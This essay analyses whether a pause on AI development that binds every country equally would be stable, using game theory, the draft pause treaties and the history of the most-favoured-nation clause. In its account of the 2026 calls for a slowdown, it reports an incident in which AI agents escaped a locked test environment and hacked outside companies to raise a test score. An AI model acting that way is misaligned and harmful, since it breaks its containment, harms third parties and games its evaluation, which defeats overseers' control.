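# Would a pause rule that binds everyone equally make international AI restraint more stable?

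## Agreements to pause AI, and what would make one stable

A pause on AI development is an agreed halt or cap on building AI systems more capable than a stated limit. Under some proposals for an international pause, a single event or decision would start the pause for every country, or every developer, at once, and none would owe the others any restraint before then. This appeals to rivals because nobody has to go first and nobody gets an exemption. But if starting the pause requires everyone's agreement, one refusal prevents it from starting, and everyone keeps building.

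A pause would restrict the development of new AI systems, mainly the large training runs that produce stronger models and perhaps the use of AI to do AI research. People could keep using existing models. There is no settled view on exactly where to draw the line, even for milder slowdowns. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, a question-and-answer piece for the Carnegie Endowment, Leicht and Singer (2026) mention several possible criteria: what models can do, how much computing power goes into them, and how a company divides its resources between running current models and developing new ones.

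### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

For years the people asking for an AI slowdown were mostly critics of the industry, but in the summer of 2026 the industry's own staff joined them. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) traces this change through events between April and July. On June 4 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, became the first leading laboratory to call for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a test.

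A week later, on July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, 2026) and nearly 1,400 by mid-September, according to Leicht and Singer. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools, but did not ask anyone to stop. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarised their argument as being that no company or country can slow down alone.

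In September the heads of laboratories went further. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and because the OpenAI incident suggested to him that a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. In the first step of his three-step plan, companies give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, which Anthropic committed to do at once. Companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

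Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably to Amodei's call to slow the AI race. Karpf was less impressed, and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning that race. His complaint matters well beyond one company, since any equal limit would apply both to competitors who are ahead and to those who are behind.

None of this is a call for a pause in the sense used here. Amodei wrote in September that pacing does not mean halting model training. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build the technology first. But a slowdown that includes a rival country faces the same difficulty as a pause, because someone has to hold back while unsure what the other side is doing.

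*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) describes that difficulty from both sides. If American laboratories slow down and China does not, the United States may lose its advantage in what could be the most consequential technology of the century. If China restrains its developers while believing that American laboratories are advancing in secret, it has every reason to abandon the restraint. Wagman, a former chair of the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, does not think either government is being unreasonable, because each is responding to uncertainty about what the other is doing.

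### How far Washington and Beijing have got

The two governments have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other about accidents. They have not agreed to slow anything down.

During President Trump's visit to China in May 2026, he and President Xi agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi came to Washington in September, the two sides named the dialogue and added a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. Trump also said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

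Trump's approach at home was similar. Days after Xi's visit, he and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Beijing was no keener on slowing down. Leicht and Singer noted that its foreign ministry had already dismissed Amodei's September essay as "fearmongering". Singer thought the reaction reflected geopolitics more than a permanent position, and might change if Chinese companies saw dangerous behaviour in their own models.

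In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue would also cover ways of testing advanced models before release. The dialogue included no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). On November 17, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

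Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The most concrete result came a day later, when Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Analysts said new American curbs on AI chips were straining the relationship (CNA, *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026).

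The existing hotline and forum are useful in an accident, but neither lets one government check what the other is building, since callers on a hotline choose what to report.

### Three tests of stability

People can mean quite different things when they call an agreement "stable", and a pause may be stable in one sense but not in another. Three tests distinguish these senses.

- **Joining.** Do the states whose absence would matter sign up?
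- **Compliance.** Once in, does each state keep the pause when it could break it? Breaking it, openly or in secret, while others keep it is *defection*.
- **Trust.** Does each state believe that the others are complying?

Trust needs its own test because it can fail even when everyone complies. Two governments might both be keeping a pause, and one might still resume development because it wrongly suspects the other. A pause can also look stable for years while somebody cheats. Designing a pause to do better on one test can make it do worse on another. Intrusive inspection should help with trust, but a state that objects to inspectors on its soil may refuse to join.

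*Free riding*, which means enjoying the benefits of others' restraint without restraining oneself, threatens both participation in a pause and compliance with it. If the leading countries paused and the world became safer as a result, a country outside the pause would share in the safety and could use the time to catch up. But Leicht argued that if even one major developer breaks ranks, "we still face almost as much risk". On that view, a leading power cannot really free ride, because continuing development would destroy most of the safety it hoped to enjoy, although a country far behind the frontier could do so, at least until it caught up.

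### The prisoners' dilemma and the assurance game

Two simple models from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, describe the problem. In both, two countries, A and B, can each keep the pause or break it. Each cell in the tables below gives the value of the outcome to A, then its value to B. Higher numbers are better, and all the numbers are illustrative.

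In the **prisoners' dilemma**, breaking the deal pays even if the other side keeps it:

| | B keeps the pause | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the pause** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A breaks it** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps the pause, A gets 3 by keeping it and 4 by breaking it. If B breaks the pause, A gets 1 by keeping it and 2 by breaking it. So A does better by breaking the pause, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore break it and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both kept it.

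In the **assurance game**, keeping the deal pays if the other side does:

| | B keeps the pause | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the pause** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A breaks it** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The only change is that each country now prefers a mutual pause to racing alone. If A expects B to keep the pause, A wants to keep it too. If A expects B to break it, A breaks it first. Both countries could therefore still end up racing, but only because each fears the other will cheat.

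In the assurance game, A's choice depends on *p*, its estimate of the probability that B will keep the pause. Keeping is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to A and breaking is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so keeping is better when *p* is above one half. If A thinks that pausing alone would mean permanent defeat, we can replace the 1 with −7. A then still prefers a mutual pause to any other outcome, but it will keep the pause only if *p* is above nine tenths. In the prisoners' dilemma no level of confidence is enough, because with the numbers in the first table, breaking is worth exactly 1 more than keeping at every value of *p*.

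The two games require different treaties. In an assurance game, each side needs evidence that the other is pausing. Inspections, shared data and clear rules can raise each side's confidence until keeping the pause is the sensible choice, though with stakes as high as −7 the evidence must be very good. In a prisoners' dilemma, evidence alone doesn't help, because a country certain that its rival has paused still gains by racing ahead. The treaty then has to change the payoffs, so that cheating is likely to be detected and leaves the cheater worse off when it is. Equal rules don't do this by themselves, because two governments with the same obligations can be equally tempted to cheat.

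Which of the two games governments are playing depends on how one would act if it were *sure* its rival had paused, and public statements contain little evidence of that. Axios called the situation a "classic prisoner's dilemma" for both countries and laboratories, on the grounds that any of them slowing down alone risks defeat. But pausing alone is always the worst outcome in both tables, so this risk doesn't show which game applies. The same is true of the competitive pressure the open letter warned about.

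Wagman's account is closer to the assurance game. She wrote that holding back makes sense for either government only when it is confident enough that its rival is held back too. She also wrote that neither gains from losing control of systems that can copy themselves or evade oversight. If racing alone probably ends in such a loss of control, winning the race is not worth much. Yet her remedy partly fits the prisoners' dilemma, since she wants cheating to be detectable enough, and bad enough for the cheater, "that compliance becomes strategically rational". Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher whom Axios quoted, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, which also suggests a race nobody would want to win. Trump's wish to preserve American leadership suggests instead that being ahead is very valuable.

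Whether a pause is stable probably depends more on what the two governments believe about the danger of AI than on fixed features of their countries. A government that expects to keep control of advanced AI will see it as a prize, while one that expects to lose control will see it as a danger to both countries. The two governments may disagree, which matters even if one of them is in an assurance game, meaning it prefers to pause as long as the other does. If the other is tempted to keep developing AI, the first can't count on mutual restraint.

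A government may also prefer a race to a mutual pause, a situation game theorists call *deadlock*. Axios reported that roughly 40% of the US stock market is now tied to expectations about AI, which gives Washington a reason to dislike even a pause that everyone kept. The public positions of both governments in late 2026 are consistent with deadlock. If both do prefer a race, no wording of an agreement will produce a pause until they change their minds.

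### Two answers about equal rules

If both governments do come to want a pause, one option is to bind everyone equally, because equal rules remove grounds for suspicion. If no country has a special exemption, no rival has to wonder what an exempt laboratory is doing, and any development above the limit is a breach whoever carries it out. If nobody has to stop until all the required parties stop, no government has to pause alone, which is the worst outcome for a government in both games. Equal terms are also easier to defend at home. Bessent said he wanted a relationship with China built on "balance and reciprocity". Trade negotiators have long used a related promise, the most-favoured-nation clause, under which a country gives each treaty partner any advantage it grants to another.

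The other answer is that such a rule gives every required state a veto and ignores how much their positions differ. The government least concerned about the danger can hold out or demand concessions before signing. The same limit also affects countries differently. A cap at today's level might preserve the leader's advantage and keep the follower from catching up, while the leader would worry that a pause gave others time to draw level. Singer read Beijing's hostility to the September calls partly as opposition to American containment of China's economy. On this view, an agreement should start with willing states, give them duties that fit their positions, and bring in others as it can. Amodei's plan is unequal in this way, with coordination among democracies as one step, talks with China as another, and American export controls in place throughout. It can begin without China's signature,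 but it gives Beijing a reason to suspect that the slowdown is meant to keep China behind.

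## What "the same rule for everyone" and "all or nothing" mean

A treaty can treat countries alike in one respect and differently in another. One treaty might limit every member to the same size of training run but let one member exceed the limit for military work. Another might give every member identical duties but bind each one from the day it signs, whether or not its rivals have signed. Both have "the same rule for everyone" in some sense, but a cautious government might expect more from those words than either treaty provides.

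### Four separate properties

Suppose three countries, A, B and C, want to limit the training of new AI systems.

With *uniform obligations*, every country accepts the same duty. A, B and C might each promise not to train any system using more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Their treaty need not be equal in any other way. It could give A alone the right to exceed the limit for its armed forces, bind each country only once that country ratifies, and let each country decide for itself when to resume training larger systems.

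*Uniform exemptions* give every country the same exceptions on the same terms, even if the countries' duties differ. For example, A's limit could be twice as high as B's and C's, while all three may exceed their limits for medical research if the same inspector approves.

A treaty is *all-or-nothing* if it binds no country until every required country has joined. Its terms can still be very unequal. Country A might have to stop training, B to halve it and C only to report it, with a month for A to comply and a year for C. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Britain and the United States more battleships than Japan, France or Italy, but it took effect only after all five had ratified it.

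A *single switch* is one event or decision that starts or ends the pause for every party at once. A treaty has a single switch if, for example, an international panel can order all members to stop training at the same time. This is true even if members joined in different years, with different limits and exemptions, and some large countries never joined.

A *non-discriminatory* rule must give everyone the same obligations and the same exemptions. It need not be all-or-nothing or have a switch.

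These properties address different worries. The all-or-nothing condition addresses the fear of pausing alone. Uniform exemptions, or preferably none, address suspicion about a rival's exempt laboratory. A government that fears its rival will resume a few months early needs a shared decision on when the pause ends. Uniform obligations alone don't settle any of these worries.

Much also depends on which countries are required. A two-country treaty that needs both parties is all-or-nothing in the same sense as one that needs all 193 members of the United Nations, but far fewer countries could hold out.

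### An early version of the switch

*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that AI companies test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause certain research and development, and the other developers, once notified, would pause related work too. They would resume after taking precautions and meeting safety thresholds. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposals made since 2023, lists some capabilities that such tests might look for, including deception, cyber-attack and self-replication.

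One company's failed test therefore interrupts work at every company in the scheme, including those that have built nothing dangerous. But the scheme is not all-or-nothing, because the developer whose model failed is supposed to stop first, without waiting to see whether the others follow.

Anthropic suggested a different trigger in June 2026. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that the company wanted AI laboratories, including its own, to prepare to slow down together once AI systems start to create the next generation of systems. This trigger is harder to define than a failed test, because models already do part of the work of building their successors and somebody would have to decide how much of that work should trigger a slowdown.

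### Equal wording and unequal effect

Even a rule with identical wording for everyone can help one country and hurt another. Suppose the leading country is seven months ahead, so that its rival has today what the leader had seven months ago. The real gap may be similar. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

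Suppose also that both countries have been improving at the same speed. The table shows the leader's remaining advantage under three kinds of uniform rule, measured in months of progress at the old speed. The figures assume everybody complies and nobody has to delete an existing model.

| Rule, identical for both countries | Lead after 6 months | Lead after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze: nobody goes beyond their own best model | 7 | 7 |
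| Cap at the leader's current level | 1 | 0 |
| Cap four months of progress above the leader | 5 | 0 |
| Cap three months of progress below the leader | 3 | 3 |
| Cap below both countries' current models | 7 | 7 |
| Both halve their training compute | 7 | 7 |

While a freeze lasts, it preserves the leading country's advantage. Both countries follow the same rule, but it forbids the follower from building something the leader already has, so the follower will probably object.

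A cap at the leader's current level has nearly the opposite effect. The leader stops immediately, while the follower continues for seven months and catches up. If the cap is higher, the leader keeps its whole advantage until it reaches the cap, then loses a month of it every month. If the cap is between the two countries' current levels, the follower closes only part of the gap. If both have already passed the cap, neither can advance, so it works like a freeze. Whether the leader keeps its advantage therefore depends on the level of the cap, even when the cap is the same for everyone.

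The percentage cut is harder to judge. If halving *training compute*, the computing power a country devotes to training, also halves the speed of progress, the distance between the two countries stays the same, but the follower needs fourteen months instead of seven to reach the leader's current position. A cut can also leave the weaker country unable to compete. If the leader has 1,000 units of computing power, the follower has 400, and a competitive training run needs 300, then halving leaves the leader with enough at 500 units and the follower with too little at 200. If both countries can still advance, the cut is a slowdown rather than a pause.

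Most real proposals cap computing power, because inspectors can measure it more easily than capability. But Scher and colleagues point out that models trained with a given amount of computation become more capable as algorithms and data improve. So a country with better methods could stay ahead under an identical limit, which is one reason to restrict research as well as training.

### Duties and exemptions in the proposed treaties

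Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to prevent superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) from being created until people can build it safely. Their draft agreement prohibits any training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. A related draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, sets a similar limit in legal language, under which "Each Party agrees to ban and prohibit AI training above the following thresholds". It also bans using more than 10^23 operations to further train an existing model, which would stop a leader from improving its best model in large steps.

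Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". The comparison above suggests that this might not happen immediately. They gave DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and gpt-oss-120B, an American one, as examples of models trained slightly above the 10^24 limit. Because both countries have already passed the cap, it would leave the gap between their existing models roughly unchanged. The United States would give up the chance to widen that gap, along with any advantage that fades during the halt.

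The duties in these drafts are the same for every country, but the exemptions are only partly so. Under *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a fifteen-member council can permit larger runs by a two-thirds vote, for purposes such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles. Exemptions are granted for activities, so any member could benefit from one. But the five permanent members of the UN Security Council have reserved seats, while the other members take turns in the remaining ten. An exemption needs ten votes, so the permanent five can't grant one by themselves, but they can block one with a single additional vote. Scher and colleagues' proposal would concentrate power further, starting with a council of only the United States and China.

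Several of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed contain another kind of exemption, for a single international laboratory. In Tolga Bilge's draft treaty, for example, only a joint laboratory may develop models above 10^23 operations, and nobody may exceed 2.5 × 10^25. No country gets special permission, but one that hosts the laboratory or supplies most of its staff might learn much more than the others.

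Scholefield and colleagues rejected this arrangement for their Conditional AI Safety Treaty, writing that "we do not propose exemptions for an international research institute". Ideally, the treaty would cover civilian and military models, whether companies or governments build them, so at least in its wording it is the most clearly non-discriminatory of the proposals.

The campaign group PauseAI (2024) also wants one limit for everybody. Its proposal would ban training general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, unless "their safety can be guaranteed". Any developer could qualify for this exception, though the richest would presumably do so first.

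### Who has to join

Scher and colleagues wrote that "for a halt to be effective, it must extend to all countries." This describes what would make a halt work. It doesn't set when any country's duties begin, so it isn't an all-or-nothing rule. They expect a coalition led by the United States and China to start the halt and then bring in other countries with security benefits, access to AI infrastructure and, where necessary, sanctions. As a last resort, the coalition would disrupt dangerous projects elsewhere. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would also deny countries outside the treaty the AI chips that could lead to superintelligence.

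MIRI's approach is close to the reverse of an all-or-nothing rule, which releases everyone else if a required country stays out. MIRI would have the others stop anyway and put pressure on the hold-out.

PauseAI's proposal has the broadest requirement of any: "This treaty needs to be signed by all UN member states." PauseAI wants a worldwide treaty because it doubts that countries will risk their competitive position for long if others don't pause. But it doesn't want countries to wait for the treaty. The proposal says that individual countries "can and should implement this measure right now", with the United States, or just California, as the obvious place to begin.

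Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, the condition is risk. AI development above a certain size continues unless auditors find it unacceptably dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues think the treaty would need the United States and China to be effective, but they don't propose that the parties owe nothing until both have joined.

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has come closest to proposing an all-or-nothing bargain. Its proposal, Plan A, was published in July 2026, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Plan A is a story about what the group thinks governments should do, not a draft treaty. In *AI 2040*, the group's announcement of the plan, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays it to 2040. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a contributor calls a joint regulatory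 regime with China the plan's "linchpin". American officials in the story want to slow down, but their analysts tell them that China would carry on without them. Joint regulation lets both countries take their time "without having to worry about the other one cutting corners", according to Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*. Plan A therefore follows all-or-nothing logic with two required parties.

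Plan A would not preserve the leader's advantage. It is intended to bring many companies and countries up near the frontier, according to *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, so in this respect it resembles a cap more than a freeze. It also pauses only part of AI development. Software progress stops around 2030, but the world's computing power keeps growing, about a hundredfold by 2033 and a further hundredfold by 2040, according to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. Forethought objects that the extra computing power would make progress much faster if the deal broke down. I think this risk is separate from unequal treatment, since both countries would face it.

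### What starts and ends the pause

None of these treaties has a pause rule as simple as the one Alaga and Schuett proposed. Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, government safety institutes audit each large model. If they find one too dangerous, "states parties should ensure its development is paused". The pause covers only that model, and every other developer continues. PauseAI would have an international agency approve large training runs, so the agency would lift the pause one run at a time.

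*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* comes closer to an all-or-nothing switch. The head of its proposed agency could immediately change the training limit for every member if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

The missing switch is a serious gap in Plan A. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* grants that the plan describes in detail how to make the use of computing power visible to governments, but objects that the deal has "no actual decision procedures". Two governments could monitor each other's data centres perfectly and still disagree about when to resume.

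### The two company proposals

In November 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic each suggested rules for the whole industry. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman set out two principles in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*: "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and "progress beyond successive capability thresholds should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". They argue that shared rules would keep cautious laboratories from falling behind. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quotes them calling their commitment one that "every frontier lab should be willing to make".

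The proposal leaves out most of the details of what sounds like one rule for everyone. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. It is also unclear whether one laboratory's proof of safety would let all of them past a threshold or only that laboratory. If only that one could proceed, the limit would work like a licence, and the company with the best safety evidence could pull further ahead. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, thought the proposal was a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a bit harsh, since a requirement to demonstrate safeguards could stop a company that has none. But nobody could yet tell whether a company had broken the requirement.

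Amodei more specifically proposes that a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for its own AI research. The wait is counted separately for each model, so no single event starts the pause for everyone. A company can also adopt the rule without waiting for competitors to agree, as Anthropic has already done with a 14-day version. Mowshowitz (2026) notes with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that American states can exceed. Companies could then face different duties in different states.

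A neutrally worded rule can still favour one side. Anthropic's commitment applies to "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities", as quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). If a law used the same words, and "the frontier" meant the best model anywhere, a company seven months behind could always use its new models immediately, while the leader would have to wait.

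The effect might be substantial. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) adds the waiting period to the AI Futures Project's model of how AI speeds up its own development. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are fairly short because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. But if only the leader had to wait, 126 days would be more than half of a seven-month lead.

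### Which proposals meet the strict definitions

| Proposal | Same duties? | Same exemptions? | All-or-nothing? | Single switch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues and the related draft | Yes | Partly: a council with reserved seats decides | No | Partly: the agency can change the limit for all |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| PauseAI | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| AI Futures Project's Plan A | Broadly | Unclear | In spirit, for two countries | Undefined |
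| Altman and Brockman | Intended | Unclear | Unclear | Undefined |
| Amodei | A shared minimum | Unclear | No | No |

Only the Conditional AI Safety Treaty and PauseAI's proposal are strictly non-discriminatory, and neither is all-or-nothing. MIRI's drafts come close to equal treatment, but they rely on pressure against outsiders and give some countries more say over the exceptions. Plan A is the strongest candidate for all-or-nothing, provided that only the United States and China count as required parties. Altman and Brockman's limits sound universal but are too vague to classify. Amodei's waiting period is a minimum standard that one company has already begun to follow.

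None of the six proposals clearly combines equal duties, equal exemptions, an all-or-nothing condition and a single switch. Most call for every important country or company to take part, but favour letting some begin over letting one refusal stop them all.

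## The most-favoured-nation clause and how far it resembles a pause rule

No government has tried any of these pause rules, but governments have centuries of experience with another promise of equal treatment, the most-favoured-nation (MFN) clause. A country that grants MFN treatment promises its treaty partner terms at least as good as those it gives any other country, on tariffs or whatever else the treaty covers. Despite the name, this does not favour the partner over other countries. Rasulov, Geiß and Hilf (2021), in *Most-Favoured-Nation Clause*, an encyclopedia entry on international law, explain that the promise covers later deals as well as existing ones, and that countries owe each other this treatment only if they have agreed to it by treaty.

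### A tariff cut among three countries

Suppose country A charges a 20% tariff on steel from both B and C. B offers to cut its tariff on A's wheat from 15% to 5% if A cuts its tariff on B's steel to 10%, and A accepts. A's tariff on C's steel then depends on what A promised C earlier.

| A's earlier promise to C | Tariff on B's steel | Tariff on C's steel | What C must give |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 20% | Nothing |
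| Unconditional MFN | 10% | 10% | Nothing |
| Conditional MFN | 10% | 10% if C pays, otherwise 20% | A concession matching B's, such as its own wheat cut |

Under the unconditional clause, C gets the tariff cut that B negotiated without giving anything in return. A can then no longer offer C that cut in exchange for lower tariffs on its own exports. Rasulov and colleagues note that this can discourage A from making concessions at all. But C no longer has to worry about what A might offer B next year. They think this reassurance can reduce tension between governments, and people hope an equal pause would do the same.

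The clause doesn't limit how high tariffs can be, so A could charge everyone 50% and still keep its promise. MFN requires each country to treat its partners alike, but A, B and C can each set a different tariff. Most pause proposals instead contain a uniform obligation, such as a single cap on training runs. The trade equivalent of that cap would be a treaty fixing the same steel tariff for every country.

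### How governments moved between the two forms

Mediterranean merchants used early versions of the clause in the Middle Ages, and until the late eighteenth century it was often unconditional. The conditional form first appeared in the 1778 Treaty of Amity and Commerce between the United States and France. If either country granted a favour to a third country, its treaty partner would receive the same favour, but had to give whatever the third country had given in return, if anything.

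In 1787 John Jay, then in charge of American foreign affairs, defended this condition. He argued that if France had bought a privilege at a great price, the Dutch could ask for it at the same price but not for nothing. The United States (2026) quoted Jay with approval in a paper for the World Trade Organization (WTO), which has administered the main global trade agreements since 1995.

The condition turned a promise of equal treatment into a promise to negotiate. C had to offer something in return for A's lower steel tariff, and A could reply that the offer was worth less than B's. This suited the United States, which wanted to protect its growing industries, and the French treaty's wording became the model for nearly all US commercial treaties until 1923. In Europe the conditional form was common only from about 1830 to 1860.

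Britain and France ended that period with the Cobden–Chevalier treaty of 1860, in which they gave each other unconditional MFN treatment. Other European governments then signed similar treaties with one another. If France lowered a duty for one partner, all its other partners with an unconditional clause got the lower duty too. This network lasted until the First World War.

The clause wasn't always mutual. European powers extracted one-way MFN promises from the Ottoman Empire and China, and the 1919 peace treaty made Germany give the victorious Allies unconditional MFN treatment for five years. This put the Allies on equal terms with one another in the German market but gave Germany no such right in theirs.

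In 1923 the United States switched to the unconditional form. Rasulov and colleagues attribute the switch to the country's changed position in the world economy, which presumably made guaranteed access to foreign markets more valuable than the ability to bargain over each concession. In 1947 the United States pressed for unconditional wording in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Article I requires members to extend any advantage given to one country's product "immediately and unconditionally to the like product" of all other members.

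Cebi and Ludema (2002), in *The Rise and Fall of the Most-Favored-Nation Clause*, describe 1947 as arguably the clause's high point. Members were entitled to equal treatment however they behaved, so they find it puzzling that large countries were enthusiastic about the clause. They explain this with an economic model in which large countries gain from the clause while smaller countries have little to export, but lose from it once those exports grow. The American record fits this fairly well. The United States wanted conditions on equal treatment when its industries were young, dropped them as it became dominant, and wants them back now that it believes others gain more than it does. A government that today favours an AI pause binding everyone equally might also change its mind if its position in AI changed.

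### The standing departures from equal treatment

Equal treatment was incomplete even in 1947. GATT left some existing preferences in place, and its Article XXIV allows customs unions and free-trade areas, whose members charge each other lower tariffs than they charge outsiders. To qualify, members must remove barriers on "substantially all the trade" among themselves and must not raise barriers against outsiders. The United States complains that many governments long ago abandoned the requirement to cover nearly all trade. Some never submitted their agreements for review, and others ignored American objections about the products they had left out.

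Developing countries have a separate exception. Richer countries began granting them lower tariffs in 1971, and a 1979 decision called the Enabling Clause confirmed the practice and let developing countries reduce tariffs for one another. The WTO has no test of which countries are "developing", so members decide for themselves. By a British count that the United States cites, more than three quarters of members have access to some kind of special treatment. A pause that gave easier terms to "countries behind in AI" would have the same problem unless it defined them by something inspectors could measure, such as installed computing power.

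Governments again departed from unconditional MFN in the Tokyo Round, the GATT negotiations of 1973–79. Large countries objected that smaller ones were refusing to lower their own trade barriers while benefiting from everyone else's reductions. The US Congress told American negotiators to apply conditional MFN, as Cebi and Ludema recount, and several of the resulting agreements, called codes, applied only to the countries that signed them.

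Both approaches still exist in the WTO. Countries in the Information Technology Agreement give its benefits to every WTO member, including those that conceded nothing. Parties to the Agreement on Government Procurement give its benefits only to one another. The United States prefers the second arrangement because it gives outsiders a reason to join.

Governments disagree about how much of MFN remains after all these exceptions. The United States calls it a principle "largely honored in the breach". China says 72% of world trade in goods still takes place on MFN terms, according to Kanth (2026), in *WTO*, a report for the Third World Network. Each government has an interest in its version, but both can be true, because a rule can cover most trade and still have exceptions that nobody polices.

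### Country-by-country tariffs since 2025

In April 2025 President Trump made the largest recent departure from the MFN rule without using any of these exceptions. He announced tariffs of at least 10%, with different rates for many countries, apparently calculated from each country's trade imbalance with the United States. A Lowy Institute article concluded that charging different countries different rates on the same products violated the rule.

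On February 20, 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind many of these tariffs didn't authorise them. Trump replaced them with a 10% tariff on products from all countries, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). For a few months this brought American policy closer to equal treatment. A single rate for everyone can satisfy an MFN clause, even if it breaks a separate promise to cap tariffs.

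The single rate expired in July. CBS News' *Here are the new tariff rates on 60 countries* (2026) reported that Trump replaced it with rates of 10 to 12.5 per cent on goods from 60 economies, which his administration accused of failing to ban forced labour. In November his trade representative found that 14 economies, including China, had excess manufacturing capacity that burdened American commerce, and proposed action against them (USTR, 2026). The Star's *US proposes new tariffs on China a week after Trump-Xi summit* (2026) reported that the proposed increases were 15 to 20 per cent.

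Unlike the April 2025 rates, the 2026 tariffs are supposed to depend on a country's behaviour, so any country could in principle avoid them by changing its policies. But the United States alone decides which countries have done so, which gives other countries little of the assurance that MFN was meant to provide. An AI pause would have the same defect if one government judged everyone's compliance, even if the standard were the same for all.

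The United States also wants to change the rule itself. In an earlier WTO paper, it argued that MFN belonged to a time when economies were expected to converge on free markets, and that having to offer everyone the same terms produces "an all-or-nothing approach that typically ends in 'nothing'" (United States, 2025). But MFN is not all-or-nothing in the sense used for a pause, because A and B can make their steel-for-wheat deal without C's signature. The clause does make the deal less attractive to A, which must also lower its tariff for C.

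The 2026 American paper proposed exploring whether MFN treatment could depend on a country's openness, transparency and commitment to fair competition. The European Union also wants to reconsider MFN and suggests sectoral agreements whose benefits go only to participants. China wants MFN to remain the bedrock of the WTO. According to Kanth's account of an official summary, many members would rather reaffirm the founding principles than renegotiate them.

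Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) records no meaningful outcome on reform from the March ministerial conference. On November 30, the WTO's director-general warned that negotiations in general were moving too slowly (WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026)). The next conference is due in 2028.

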